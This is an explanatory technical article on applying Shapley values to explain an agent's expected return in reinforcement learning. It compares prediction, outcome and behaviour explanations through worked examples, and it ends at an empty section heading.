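# Explaining expected return in reinforcement learning with Shapley values

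## What are expected return, temporal credit assignment and Shapley values?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision, the agent receives a number called a reward. The agent aims to maximize its return, which is the total of these rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Researchers judge an agent by its expected return, the average over many runs.

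Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work fairly among the people who did it. They are now commonly used to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, with the model's inputs taking the place of the people. Developers might also use them to explain why an agent earns the return it does, but they fit this problem less naturally. A model makes a prediction once, from an input it is given, whereas an agent earns its return over many steps and its decisions affect what it sees next.

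### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state of its environment, $S_t$, and chooses an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and observes a new state, $S_{t+1}$. The next state and reward may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a condition on the state rather than on the decision process. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Many tasks, such as games of chess, fall into separate episodes. Each episode ends in a terminal state, and the next one starts afresh.

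A state usually consists of features, which are the numbers or symbols that the agent observes. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of an agent on a grid, whose features are its x and y coordinates. In noughts and crosses, the features are the nine squares, each of which holds an X, an O or nothing. The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. It may give one action in each state a probability of 1, so that the agent always does the same thing in the same state.

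The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, each later reward multiplied by a further factor of the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

When $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and distant rewards get more weight as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A discount below 1 also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, if the rewards are bounded. The return can be written recursively as $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, so small examples are easy to work out backwards from the end.

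Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the same state can lead to different returns on different occasions. The value function gives the average, that is, the expected return from each state when the agent follows the policy:

$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The action value, $q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on. State values and action values both depend on the policy. For example, a winning chess position has a higher value for a player who knows how to win it than for a beginner. In large tasks the exact values are infeasible to compute, so the agent uses a learned approximation, called a value estimate.

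The policy also affects how often the agent is in each state. These frequencies make up the steady-state distribution, $p^\pi(s)$, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines as the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$.

### Three rooms

For example, suppose an agent has to pass through three rooms in a row. Each room has a left door and a right door, and an arrow points to the correct one. Each arrow is equally likely to point left or right, independently of the others. The wrong door ends the episode with no reward. The correct door leads to the next room or, from room three, out of the building. Leaving the building gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The state is the pair (room number, arrow), so there are six states besides the terminal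 one. The policy is to follow the arrow.

The values follow from the recursion, starting at the end:

$$v(3, \cdot) = 1, \qquad v(2, \cdot) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9, \qquad v(1, \cdot) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

The dot stands for either arrow, since the agent does equally well whichever way the arrow points. The policy never fails, so 0.81 is the return in every episode as well as the average. In each room, the door under the arrow has an action value equal to the state's value, and the other door has an action value of 0.

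The agent visits every room once per episode, so each of the six states has a steady-state probability of 1/6. An agent that tossed a coin at every door would always visit room one, but it would reach room two in half of its episodes and room three in a quarter of them. It would therefore spend 4/7 of its time in room one, 2/7 in room two and 1/7 in room three.

### Credit for earlier decisions

The agent receives its reward on leaving room three, although a mistake at either of the first two doors would have left it with nothing. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later outcome. Marvin Minsky posed it in 1961. In chess, a common example, the player receives +1, −1 or 0 only when the game is over, and a win results from the whole sequence of moves rather than the last one (*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*,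 2026). Discounting handles the problem poorly because it gives decisions close to the reward a stronger learning signal than distant ones, regardless of how much they contributed to the outcome (*Beyond Temporal Proximity*, 2026). Passing the final reward back to every step is no better. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, notes that this credits redundant actions in a successful run and denies credit to useful actions in a failed one.

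According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), researchers agree on how to describe temporal credit assignment but much less on which quantity to measure. Many algorithms use action values or something derived from them. In one of the survey's examples, the agent's first action alone determines whether it reaches the reward. If that action is right, every later action is optimal because the agent can no longer miss the reward. Those later actions all have high action values even though none of them affects the outcome.

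Action values also don't divide the return among the actions. In the three rooms, the agent's three actions have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 2.71, while the return from the start is 0.81. Another common measure, the advantage, is the action value minus the value of the state. For this agent, the advantage of every action it takes is 0, because it always takes the same action in a given state. Both measures are good for choosing between actions, which is their purpose, but another rule is needed to get shares that add up to the total.

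### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a characteristic function $w$, which gives the payoff $w(K)$ of every coalition $K$. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty one. Suppose the players join one at a time. When player $i$ joins a coalition $K$, the payoff changes by $w(K \cup \{i\}) - w(K)$, and this change is the player's marginal contribution. It generally depends on who is there already. The Shapley value of a player is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join:

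$$\phi_i(w) = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(w(K \cup \{i\}) - w(K)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of the $n!$ possible orders in which the members of $K$ come before player $i$ and everyone else comes after. There are $|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!$ such orders.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote passes with a simple majority. The payoff is 1 if the vote passes and 0 if it fails. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two or all three can. In each order of joining, the second party to join turns a minority into a majority, so its marginal contribution is 1 and the others contribute 0.

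| Order of joining | Party that completes the majority |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each party completes the majority in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Party C, with 2 seats, therefore has as much power over the vote as a party with 49. The formula gives the same values. Party A, for example, adds 1 when it joins B alone or C alone, each with weight 1/6, and adds nothing when it comes first or last, so its value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

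Four axioms justify choosing this rule over others. By efficiency, the shares add up to the payoff of all the players together minus the payoff of the empty coalition, $w(N) - w(\emptyset)$, which is 1 in the parliament. By symmetry, two players receive the same share if they would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The three parties in the parliament are interchangeable, so these two axioms are enough to give each a share of 1/3.

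Nullity means that a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Suppose some votes in the same parliament need a two-thirds majority. Then A and B must both agree, C makes no difference, and the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Linearity means that the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each. For a package of one ordinary vote and one two-thirds vote, A and B receive 5/6 each and C receives 1/3, for a total of 2.

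Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four. The Banzhaf value, a well-known alternative, gives every coalition the same weight in the average. In the ordinary vote, it gives each party 1/2, for a total of 1.5, so it violates efficiency.

Beechey and colleagues are not quite right to add that nullity follows from the other three axioms, because efficiency in the form just given is too weak. An equal split among all the players, whatever they do, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it would give party C a third of a vote that C cannot affect. Shapley's own list contained only three axioms, but his version of efficiency was stronger, as the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows. It applied to any group that includes every player who makes a difference, so players like C get nothing.

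### A prediction as a game

The axioms determine the division only after someone has specified the payoff of every coalition. This is easy for a vote but takes some thought for the output of a model. Beechey and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts a wine's quality from features such as its acidity, pH and alcohol content. For one particular wine, the feature values are the players, and the payoff of a coalition is the model's prediction when only the features in that coalition are available. With no features available, the prediction is the average over the data. The Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction for this wine and the average prediction among the features.

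Suppose there are two features, alcohol content and acidity, and the average prediction is 5. The prediction for this wine is 6 with only the alcohol content available, 5 with only the acidity, and 7 with both. Alcohol adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Acidity adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Together they account for the 2 points by which this wine's prediction exceeds the average. Acidity receives credit even though it doesn't change the prediction on its own, because it raises the prediction when alcohol is also available. A feature that lowers the prediction would have a negative Shapley value.

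This calculation took four predictions, one for each coalition. Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so $n$ features form $2^n$ coalitions, and an exact calculation for an arbitrary model needs the payoff of every one. The nine squares of noughts and crosses give 512 coalitions, and thirty features give more than a billion. An ordinary model also requires all of its inputs, so we need a way to define its prediction when some are missing. The original approach was to retrain the model for every subset of features, which is impractical when there are many. Later methods fill in the missing values from data and approximate the Shapley values from a sample of the coalitions.

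### Dividing a return

Withholding the acidity from a wine model changes its prediction but not the wine. But if an agent in room one cannot see the arrow, it may walk through the wrong door and never see room two. The payoff could be the 0.81 that the agent earns, a trained estimate of that value, or the probability that the agent chooses the left door. Each choice defines a different game, with different shares for the features.

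The players can also be chosen in several ways. They could be the two features of the state, the room number and the arrow, or they could be the three decisions. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) lists several methods that spread credit over every time step, including Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment, which combines Shapley values with a causal model. Even the arrow might count as one player or as three, since the agent reads a new one in every room. When a payoff results from many decisions, we therefore have to choose both what to divide and which players to divide it among.

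## Why does explaining a value estimate not explain the return the agent earns?

Many agents already contain a value estimate, a model that predicts their return and is usually a neural network. An obvious way to explain the return is to treat this model like the wine model and divide its output among the features. SHAP, a Python package based on a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, can do this for almost any model that turns inputs into numbers.

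Several groups applied SHAP to value estimates in 2020 and 2021. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, applied it to the value function of an agent that handles power grid emergencies. They began publishing this work in 2020. Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, applied it to a deep Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of every action and picks the one with the highest estimate. They present the result as an explanation of the agent's policy. Their agent improved travel times by about 21% over fixed-schedule traffic lights, but this doesn't test whether the explanation is correct.

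An earlier traffic study, *Reinforcement learning with explainability for traffic signal control* (Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla, 2019), ran the same software, SHAP, on the policy itself to estimate how the road detectors at a roundabout affected the signal phase the agent selected.

Beechey and colleagues built a framework called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), which distinguishes three kinds of explanation. A behaviour explanation divides the probability of an action among the state features. An outcome explanation divides the expected return that the agent actually earns, and a prediction explanation divides an estimate of that return. Running SHAP on a value function gives a version of the prediction explanation.

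### What a prediction explanation divides

Take a state $s$ and suppose that only the features in a coalition $K$ are visible. The payoff of the coalition is the average value estimate over all the states that share the visible features, weighted by how often the agent is in them:

$$w(K) = \mathbb{E}[\,\hat v^\pi(S) \mid S_K = s_K\,] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_K)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

Here $\hat v^\pi$ is the value estimate, $s_K$ is the visible feature values, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_K)$ is the steady-state probability of $s'$ given those values. As with the wine, the Shapley values divide among the features the difference between the full estimate, $\hat v^\pi(s)$, and the average estimate over all the non-terminal states the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues justify averaging over the matching states by proving that no other function of the visible features comes closer to the full estimate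 in mean squared error.

SHAP instead fills in the hidden features with values drawn independently of the visible ones. In noughts and crosses, this can produce a board with far more crosses than noughts, which could never occur in a game. Averaging over matching states avoids such impossible inputs, but it does not solve a more serious problem.

Each $\hat v^\pi(s')$ estimates the return the agent earns when it sees the full state. Hiding a feature makes the estimate less informed, but the agent still sees that feature, so its actions and its return don't change. The resulting Shapley values measure how much each feature contributes to an observer's prediction of the return, which can be very different from how much the agent needs that feature to earn it.

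### Three examples

Beechey and colleagues demonstrate the gap on a small grid, Gridworld-A. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2, side by side in the lower row. Going north takes it to state 3 or 4 in the row above, and going north again takes it to the goal. Each action gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper one. The agent always goes north, the best action in every state. The payoffs for state 1 are as follows.

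| Visible features | States that match | Predicted return | Return earned from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| x | 1, 3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| y | 1, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| x and y | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Seeing y lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether it comes before or after x, so y has a share of −0.5 and x has a share of 0. The return in the last column never changes, because the agent would go north in any case, so both coordinates have a share of 0 in the return it earns. The −0.5 is correct for the prediction, because the lower row is one step further from the goal than the upper row and y shows which row the agent is in. But it doesn't mean that the agent is worse off for seeing y. The −0.5 also doesn't depend on how SHAP fills in hidden features, since x and y are independent in this grid and both methods give the same value.

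In noughts and crosses, the prediction explanation makes the opposite error and gives a share of 0 to features that the agent needs. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw. A draw earns 0 and a loss earns −1. In the position they examine, the agent must immediately block the opponent from completing a line. The value of every position is 0, so all 512 coalitions of squares have a payoff of 0 and the prediction explanation gives every square a share of 0. The outcome explanation gives the largest shares to the opponent's two squares, which show where the agent must block.

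Both errors occur together in the three rooms. Suppose the agent is in room one, the arrow points left, and the value estimate is exact. The six states are equally likely, so the predicted return is (0.81 + 0.9 + 1)/3, or about 0.903, when neither the room number nor the arrow is visible. Seeing only the arrow does not change this prediction, because a left arrow is equally common in all three rooms. Seeing the room number lowers it to 0.81, whether or not the arrow is visible. The room number therefore has a share of −0.093 and the arrow a share of 0.

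But the agent never uses the room number. It gets through each door by following the arrow. If it had to guess at the first door, its expected return from room one would fall from 0.81 to 0.405. The arrow receives no credit in the prediction because the expected return is the same whether the arrow points left or right. In room three, the room number's share rises to 0.097, although the agent still doesn't use it.

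These examples are extreme. In the two from Beechey and colleagues, either the policy or the value function is constant. They chose the examples for that reason and acknowledge that such tasks are uncommon, so they also compared prediction and outcome explanations in less extreme tasks, including a randomly constructed grid with 80 states. The two explanations gave different shares in every task. One task was a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper with two hidden mines. The prediction explanation gives positive shares to opened squares and negative shares to unopened ones, because a more open board usually means less uncertainty and a higher return. The outcome explanation gives most of the credit to a single opened square, the only one whose number shows where the second mine is.

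A feature can contribute positively to the return the agent earns but negatively to the value estimate. In Beechey and colleagues' small version of Mastermind, the agent has to find a two-letter code made up of As and Bs, and each wrong guess gives a reward of −1. Suppose it guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. The code must then be AB or BA. This clue makes a large positive contribution to the return because it narrows down the next guess, but a large negative contribution to the value estimate because a clue of zero would have left BB as the only possible code.

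### What prediction explanations are good for

A prediction explanation is still the right tool for examining the value estimate itself. It identifies the features that raise or lower a state's estimated value, whether or not the estimate is accurate. For instance, a developer could use it to discover that a value network relies on a feature that should be irrelevant.

An explanation of a value estimate also picks up features that affect the return without affecting any decision. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agent behaviour, points out that an outcome explanation can assign zero to a feature that is deeply embedded in the environment's dynamics, if the agent doesn't need it to decide well. The room number is such a feature. It determines how far away the reward is, so an observer forecasting the return should look at it first.

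Beechey and colleagues suggest that negative shares might also indicate what the agent should change. In their dice game, the agent holds two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each action, the game ends with probability one half, giving a reward of 1 if the dice add up to at least 10. Suppose the dice show 3 and 6. The average estimate is 0.66. The estimate is 0.45 when only the 3 is visible, 0.90 when only the 6 is visible, and 0.67 when both are, so the 3 has a share of −0.22 and the 6 a share of 0.23. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. In every state of the game, a die has a negative share exactly when this policy re-rolls it.

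Turning this into a general rule would be risky. In the Minesweeper positions above, unopened squares have negative shares whether or not they contain a mine, so an agent that tried to change every feature with a negative share would open a mine and lose the game.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use the shares more cautiously, as an aid to training. Their algorithm trains a critic to estimate values and an actor to choose actions. It repeatedly computes each feature's share in the critic's estimate and turns the shares into weights that affect how the actor learns. The critic learns faster than the actor so that the shares stay reasonably stable between policy changes. The method raised returns on three continuous-control tasks, with a modest increase in running time. If the shares direct learning towards informative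 features, they can be useful in training without explaining what the agent earns.

### Explaining the chosen action

A value estimate leaves out the effect of features on behaviour. Explaining the behaviour directly captures this effect, but does not show whether the behaviour earns a high return. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) explains the behaviour of agents that play Atari games. One agent took the same action throughout a game of Ms. Pac-Man, so the shares of its features were negligible, and they would have been negligible however good or bad that action was. The paper also describes SVERL as a study of "RL value function outputs", which fits only SVERL's prediction explanations, so the confusion between value estimates and return persists.

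Conversely, features can receive large shares in a choice that makes no difference to the return. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving vehicle reaches a junction where the left and right roads are equally short routes to its destination. The road sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the next junction, the sign shows a left arrow and 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left. Each action gives a reward of −1 and arrival gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

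Suppose a vehicle that can't see the sign turns right half the time, its average over the two junctions. The sign's direction and distance are each enough to tell the junctions apart, so they always share the credit equally. At the first junction, the three kinds of explanation give the following results.

| Quantity divided | Sign hidden | Sign visible | Share of direction | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
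| Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return earned | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign makes the vehicle turn right and indicates that the remaining distance is longer than expected. But it contributes nothing to the return, because the vehicle would do equally well by turning left.

Behaviour explanations can mislead even when the choice of action matters. In one state of another grid, Gridworld-C, Beechey and colleagues found that the x coordinate contributes more than y to the probability of the best action, yet the two contribute equally to the return. Seeing x also makes the worst action more likely, and the probability of the best action doesn't reflect the resulting loss of return.

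In the three rooms, a behaviour explanation does identify the right feature. If the agent could see nothing, it would go left half the time, so a left arrow has a share of 0.5 in the choice of the left door and the room number has a share of 0. However, the arrow's share is a share of a probability, so it does not measure how much return depends on the choice. It is 0.5 both in room one, where the wrong door reduces the return by 0.81, and in room three, where the wrong door reduces it by 1.

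### Comparing two actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, bring in the stakes by comparing the best action with an alternative. They object that SVERL's account of the expected return doesn't tell us why an agent prefers one action to another. Their method, Counterfactual Shapley Values, divides the gap between two action values among the state features. For the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$, the payoff of a coalition is

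$$w(K) = q^K(s_K, a^*) - q^K(s_K, a)$$

where $q^K$ comes from a new agent that they train using only the features in $K$. They set the payoff of the empty coalition to 0, so the shares add up to the whole gap. One variant averages the gap over all the alternatives, and another compares the values of the states to which the two actions lead.

The method does well in the three rooms, correctly giving the arrow a much larger share than the room number. In room one, the gap between the correct door and the wrong one is 0.81. An agent trained on the room number alone cannot tell the doors apart, so its gap is 0. An agent trained on the arrow alone learns to follow it. If it estimates values by averaging the returns from all its visits, its gap is 0.903, the average over the three rooms. The arrow's share is then (0.903 + 0.81)/2, or about 0.857. The room number's share is about −0.047, which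 is negative because adding the room number to the arrow lowers the forecast gap from 0.903 to 0.81.

Counterfactual Shapley Values are similar to prediction explanations, but they explain the difference between two estimates. Retraining an agent without some features lets its behaviour adapt to their absence, which an ordinary prediction explanation never does. But the payoffs then come from several agents, only one of which is the agent we wanted to explain. If that agent has learned a poor policy, the retrained ones may not share its faults. Shi and colleagues restrict their study to fully learned policies.

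Another problem is that the method gives the empty coalition a payoff of zero, which assumes that an agent that saw no features would have no advantage. In one of Shi and colleagues' grids, moving right is best in every state. From one corner, all three alternatives are worse by 2. When the alternative leaves the agent where it is, the first coordinate has a share of 0 and the second has a share of 2. When the alternative is to move down, the shares are −1.1 and 3.1. The shares add up to 2 in both cases and only the division differs, though Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that actions of equal value can differ in their usefulness. An agent that saw neither coordinate could learn to always move right and lose nothing, yet the method credits the coordinates with the whole advantage of moving right.

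## How would the agent act if part of its observation were hidden?

A policy gives the probability of each action in a complete state. It doesn't specify what the agent would do if it could see the arrow but not the room number. Any Shapley value that takes the agent's behaviour into account therefore requires a masked policy, which is the agent's assumed behaviour when some features are hidden from it. We write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the agent's actual probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_K(a \mid s)$ for the assumed probability when it sees only the features in $K$.

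Explaining the agent's behaviour requires only the masked policy. The payoff of a coalition $K$ is $\pi_K(a \mid s)$, and the Shapley values divide the difference between the action's probability with every feature visible and its probability with none. Explaining the return the agent earns also requires the masked policy, because the return depends on what the agent does when some features are hidden.

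### Two vehicles at the same junction

Beechey and colleagues show how much depends on this assumption, using the self-driving vehicle that reads road signs. The state is what the sign shows, which is (right, 10 miles) at the first junction and (left, 2 miles) at the second. They imagine two agents. Agent A follows the arrow if the arrow is visible and otherwise turns at random. Agent B can also use the distance, so at the first junction it turns right if it sees either the right arrow or the 10 miles, and turns at random only if it sees neither.

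| Probability of turning right at the first junction | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance visible | 1 | 1 |
| Only direction visible | 1 | 1 |
| Only distance visible | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Share of direction** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Share of distance** | 0 | 0.25 |

For Agent A, the direction adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second. Agent B's shares are those given earlier for this vehicle, since the agent can work out where to turn from either feature alone.

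The two agents drive identically whenever the whole sign is visible, so watching them on the road can't tell us which pair of shares is right. We have to choose a masked policy on some other basis.

### Retraining the agent or filling in a placeholder

One option is to train a new agent on the visible features alone, as Shi and colleagues do for Counterfactual Shapley Values. Beechey and colleagues object that training may not converge when the agent sees only part of the state. Even if training converges, the new agent has solved a different problem, and if the original agent did not learn from rewards, the new one may act nothing like it.

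Another difficulty is that the arrow's share in the three rooms depends on which policy retraining produces. Without the arrow, always going left, always going right and tossing a coin all earn the same on average, so training could end with any of them. Suppose the agent sees a left arrow and goes left. The arrow's share in that choice is 0 if the retrained agent always goes left, 1 if it always goes right and 0.5 if it tosses a coin.

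Retraining works better for predictions. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether a person had taken LSD, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The resulting shares agreed with those from keeping the original model and averaging its predictions over people who matched on the visible features. This makes sense because a good model with fewer inputs learns to predict the average outcome for people who share those inputs. But a retrained agent learns to earn a high return, and nothing in its training makes it act like the original agent.

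It takes less computation to keep the agent and replace each hidden feature with a fixed value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) recommends a version of this called Baseline Shapley, which takes the replacement values from a chosen reference input. The shares then explain why the output differs from the output for that reference. If the reference in the three rooms is a left arrow, the arrow's share is 0 when the agent faces a left arrow and 1 when it faces a right one. This is reasonable if the reference means something to the user, but a left arrow is no more neutral than a right one. A special symbol for "unknown" would be neutral, but an agent that never saw the symbol in training won't necessarily treat it as missing information.

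### Training with hidden inputs

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) gives such a symbol a meaning by using it during training. The paper trains agents to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to get four in a row, and hides the colours of some randomly chosen pieces on each turn. The agent can still see which squares are occupied, so it can always make a legal move. After this training, we can observe how the agent acts with missing information instead of having to assume it.

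Training with hidden colours made the agents weaker when all the colours were visible. Wäldchen and colleagues trained one agent with every colour visible, one with up to half the colours hidden and one with up to all of them hidden. With every colour visible, the agents won 94%, 66% and 47% of their games respectively against an opponent that simulated 1,000 games before each move. But the first agent's play fell towards that of a random player as more colours were hidden.

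Even the third agent's choices became essentially arbitrary in many positions when more than half the colours were hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the best move is then poorly defined and that training did too little to push the agent towards equal probabilities. The second agent never trained with more than half the colours hidden, so Wäldchen and colleagues explain its moves with partial Shapley values, which count only the orders in which at least half the colours are visible before the piece is added. These values satisfy symmetry, linearity and nullity but not efficiency, so they don't add up to the total.

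Beechey and colleagues object that a feature's importance may emerge only when enough other features are missing. This is a fair criticism of the partial values, but the third agent trained at every level of hiding, so the full calculation is possible for it. Wäldchen and colleagues took 500 positions where the agent was about to win and checked whether the three pieces with the largest shares were the ones in the winning line. The partial values identified at least two of the three winning pieces in at least 75% of positions. The full calculation, which also includes the orders with fewer visible colours, did worse.

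### Averaging the agent's own choices

The remaining options leave the agent as it is and average its action probabilities over possible values of the hidden features. Marginal averaging, which SHAP uses, keeps the visible features and takes the hidden ones from a randomly chosen state:

$$\pi_K(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\,\pi(a \mid s_K, s'_{\bar K})$$

Here $s'_{\bar K}$ is the values in $s'$ of the features outside $K$. Conditional averaging uses only states that match what is visible, as in the prediction explanation:

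$$\pi_K(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[\,\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_K = s_K\,] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_K)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Beechey and colleagues adopt the conditional version. They illustrate it on a 2 × 2 grid in which the agent moves clockwise and spends a quarter of its time in each state. The features are the state's number and its colour. In state 3, which is green, the agent goes north. If it saw nothing, it would go north with probability 0.25. Seeing only the number raises this to 1, while seeing only the colour raises it to 0.5, because state 4 is also green and the agent goes west from there. The number's share is therefore 0.625 and the colour's is 0.125. The colour also has a share of 0.125 in going west, the wrong move, because seeing the colour alone makes both moves more likely.

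As with value estimates, the argument for conditional averaging is that it gives the closest possible imitation of the original. Let $g(s_K)$ be any other rule for the probability of action $a$ that uses only the visible features. Its mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(a \mid S) - g(S_K))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(a \mid S) - \pi_K(a \mid S))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi_K(a \mid S) - g(S_K))^2\bigr]$$

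The cross term is zero because $\pi(a \mid S)$ averages to $\pi_K$ among states with the same visible features. The first part does not depend on $g$, and the second is zero only when $g$ equals $\pi_K$ in the states that the agent visits. In the three rooms with the arrow hidden, the closest imitation goes left half the time. Its error is 0.25, the lowest possible for a rule that ignores the arrow.

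This result concerns action probabilities, so the closest policy may not earn a similar return. The difference matters most when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. For these actions, Beechey and colleagues average the agent's mean action in the same way. Suppose a vehicle avoids obstacles by steering 30 degrees left or right, equally often, depending on a feature that we hide. The closest policy in squared error steers straight ahead and hits the obstacle.

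Averaging can also give some probability to actions that are impossible in the current state, such as playing on an occupied square in noughts and crosses. Beechey and colleagues set these probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. This is necessary, but it reveals something about the hidden squares, because the masked agent never tries to play on an occupied one.

### Impossible states and unused features

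Marginal and conditional averaging give the same shares when the features are independent, as the room number and the arrow are, but they can give very different shares when features are correlated. Researchers in supervised learning disagree about which to use in that case.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal averaging. In their example, a function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. The inputs are always equal in the data. When both are 1, conditional averaging gives each a share of 0.25, although the function ignores the second. Marginal averaging gives 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second. Janzing and colleagues reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so we should ask what happens when we set some inputs and leave the others alone. Setting one input does not change the others, however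 strongly the corresponding quantities are correlated in the world. The 2017 paper behind SHAP defined its values by conditional averaging and treated marginal averaging as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider marginal averaging the correct definition.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional averaging gave non-zero shares to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model depends on a feature it never uses.

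Frye and colleagues show that marginal averaging can mislead an auditor in the opposite direction. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, presumably because other features carry much of the same information as sex. The overall share assigned to sex fell to zero under marginal averaging, while conditional averaging gave similar explanations for the two networks.

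Both sides also ran tests with known answers, but each chose answers that reflect what it thinks a share should measure. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct share of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal averaging came closer, as expected, because this standard already ignores correlations. Frye and colleagues created outliers in which five of 20 features broke the usual correlations, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the largest shares. Marginal averaging failed in between a quarter and two thirds of cases, depending on the noise, and conditional averaging failed far less often. This standard was based on how the data had been generated, but the test also exposed a real fault in marginal averaging, which creates new outliers by mixing features from different data points and so distorts the model's output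 before any feature of interest is added.

The road signs make the trade-off concrete. A sign reading (right, 2) or (left, 10) never occurs, but marginal averaging asks what the vehicle would do at both. Let $a$ be the probability that it turns right at (right, 2), and $b$ the probability that it turns right at (left, 10). At the first junction, the shares in turning right are

$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{a-b}{4}$$

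If the policy uses only the arrow, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and marginal averaging gives Agent A's shares of 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance. If it uses only the distance, the shares are 0 and 0.5. Conditional averaging gives Agent B's shares of 0.25 and 0.25 in both cases, so it does not distinguish the two policies. Marginal averaging distinguishes them only by the policy's response to two signs that the vehicle has never seen, and a neural network's response to such signs might be an accident of training.

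The choice therefore depends on the purpose. To predict what happens if the distance reading fails while the arrow still works, an engineer needs to know which input the policy reads. Conditional averaging is suited to finding what information is enough to reproduce the vehicle's normal behaviour. Beechey and colleagues prefer it because neural networks tend to use every input to some extent, so unused features are rare, and because a policy's response to an undefined state is hard to interpret.

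Conditional averaging is also harder to do. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no feature value repeats in the data, any one feature identifies the whole input. All the features then get equal shares, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly either, so we need a rule for which states count as matching, or a model of how the features vary together.

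### A robot arm and a lever

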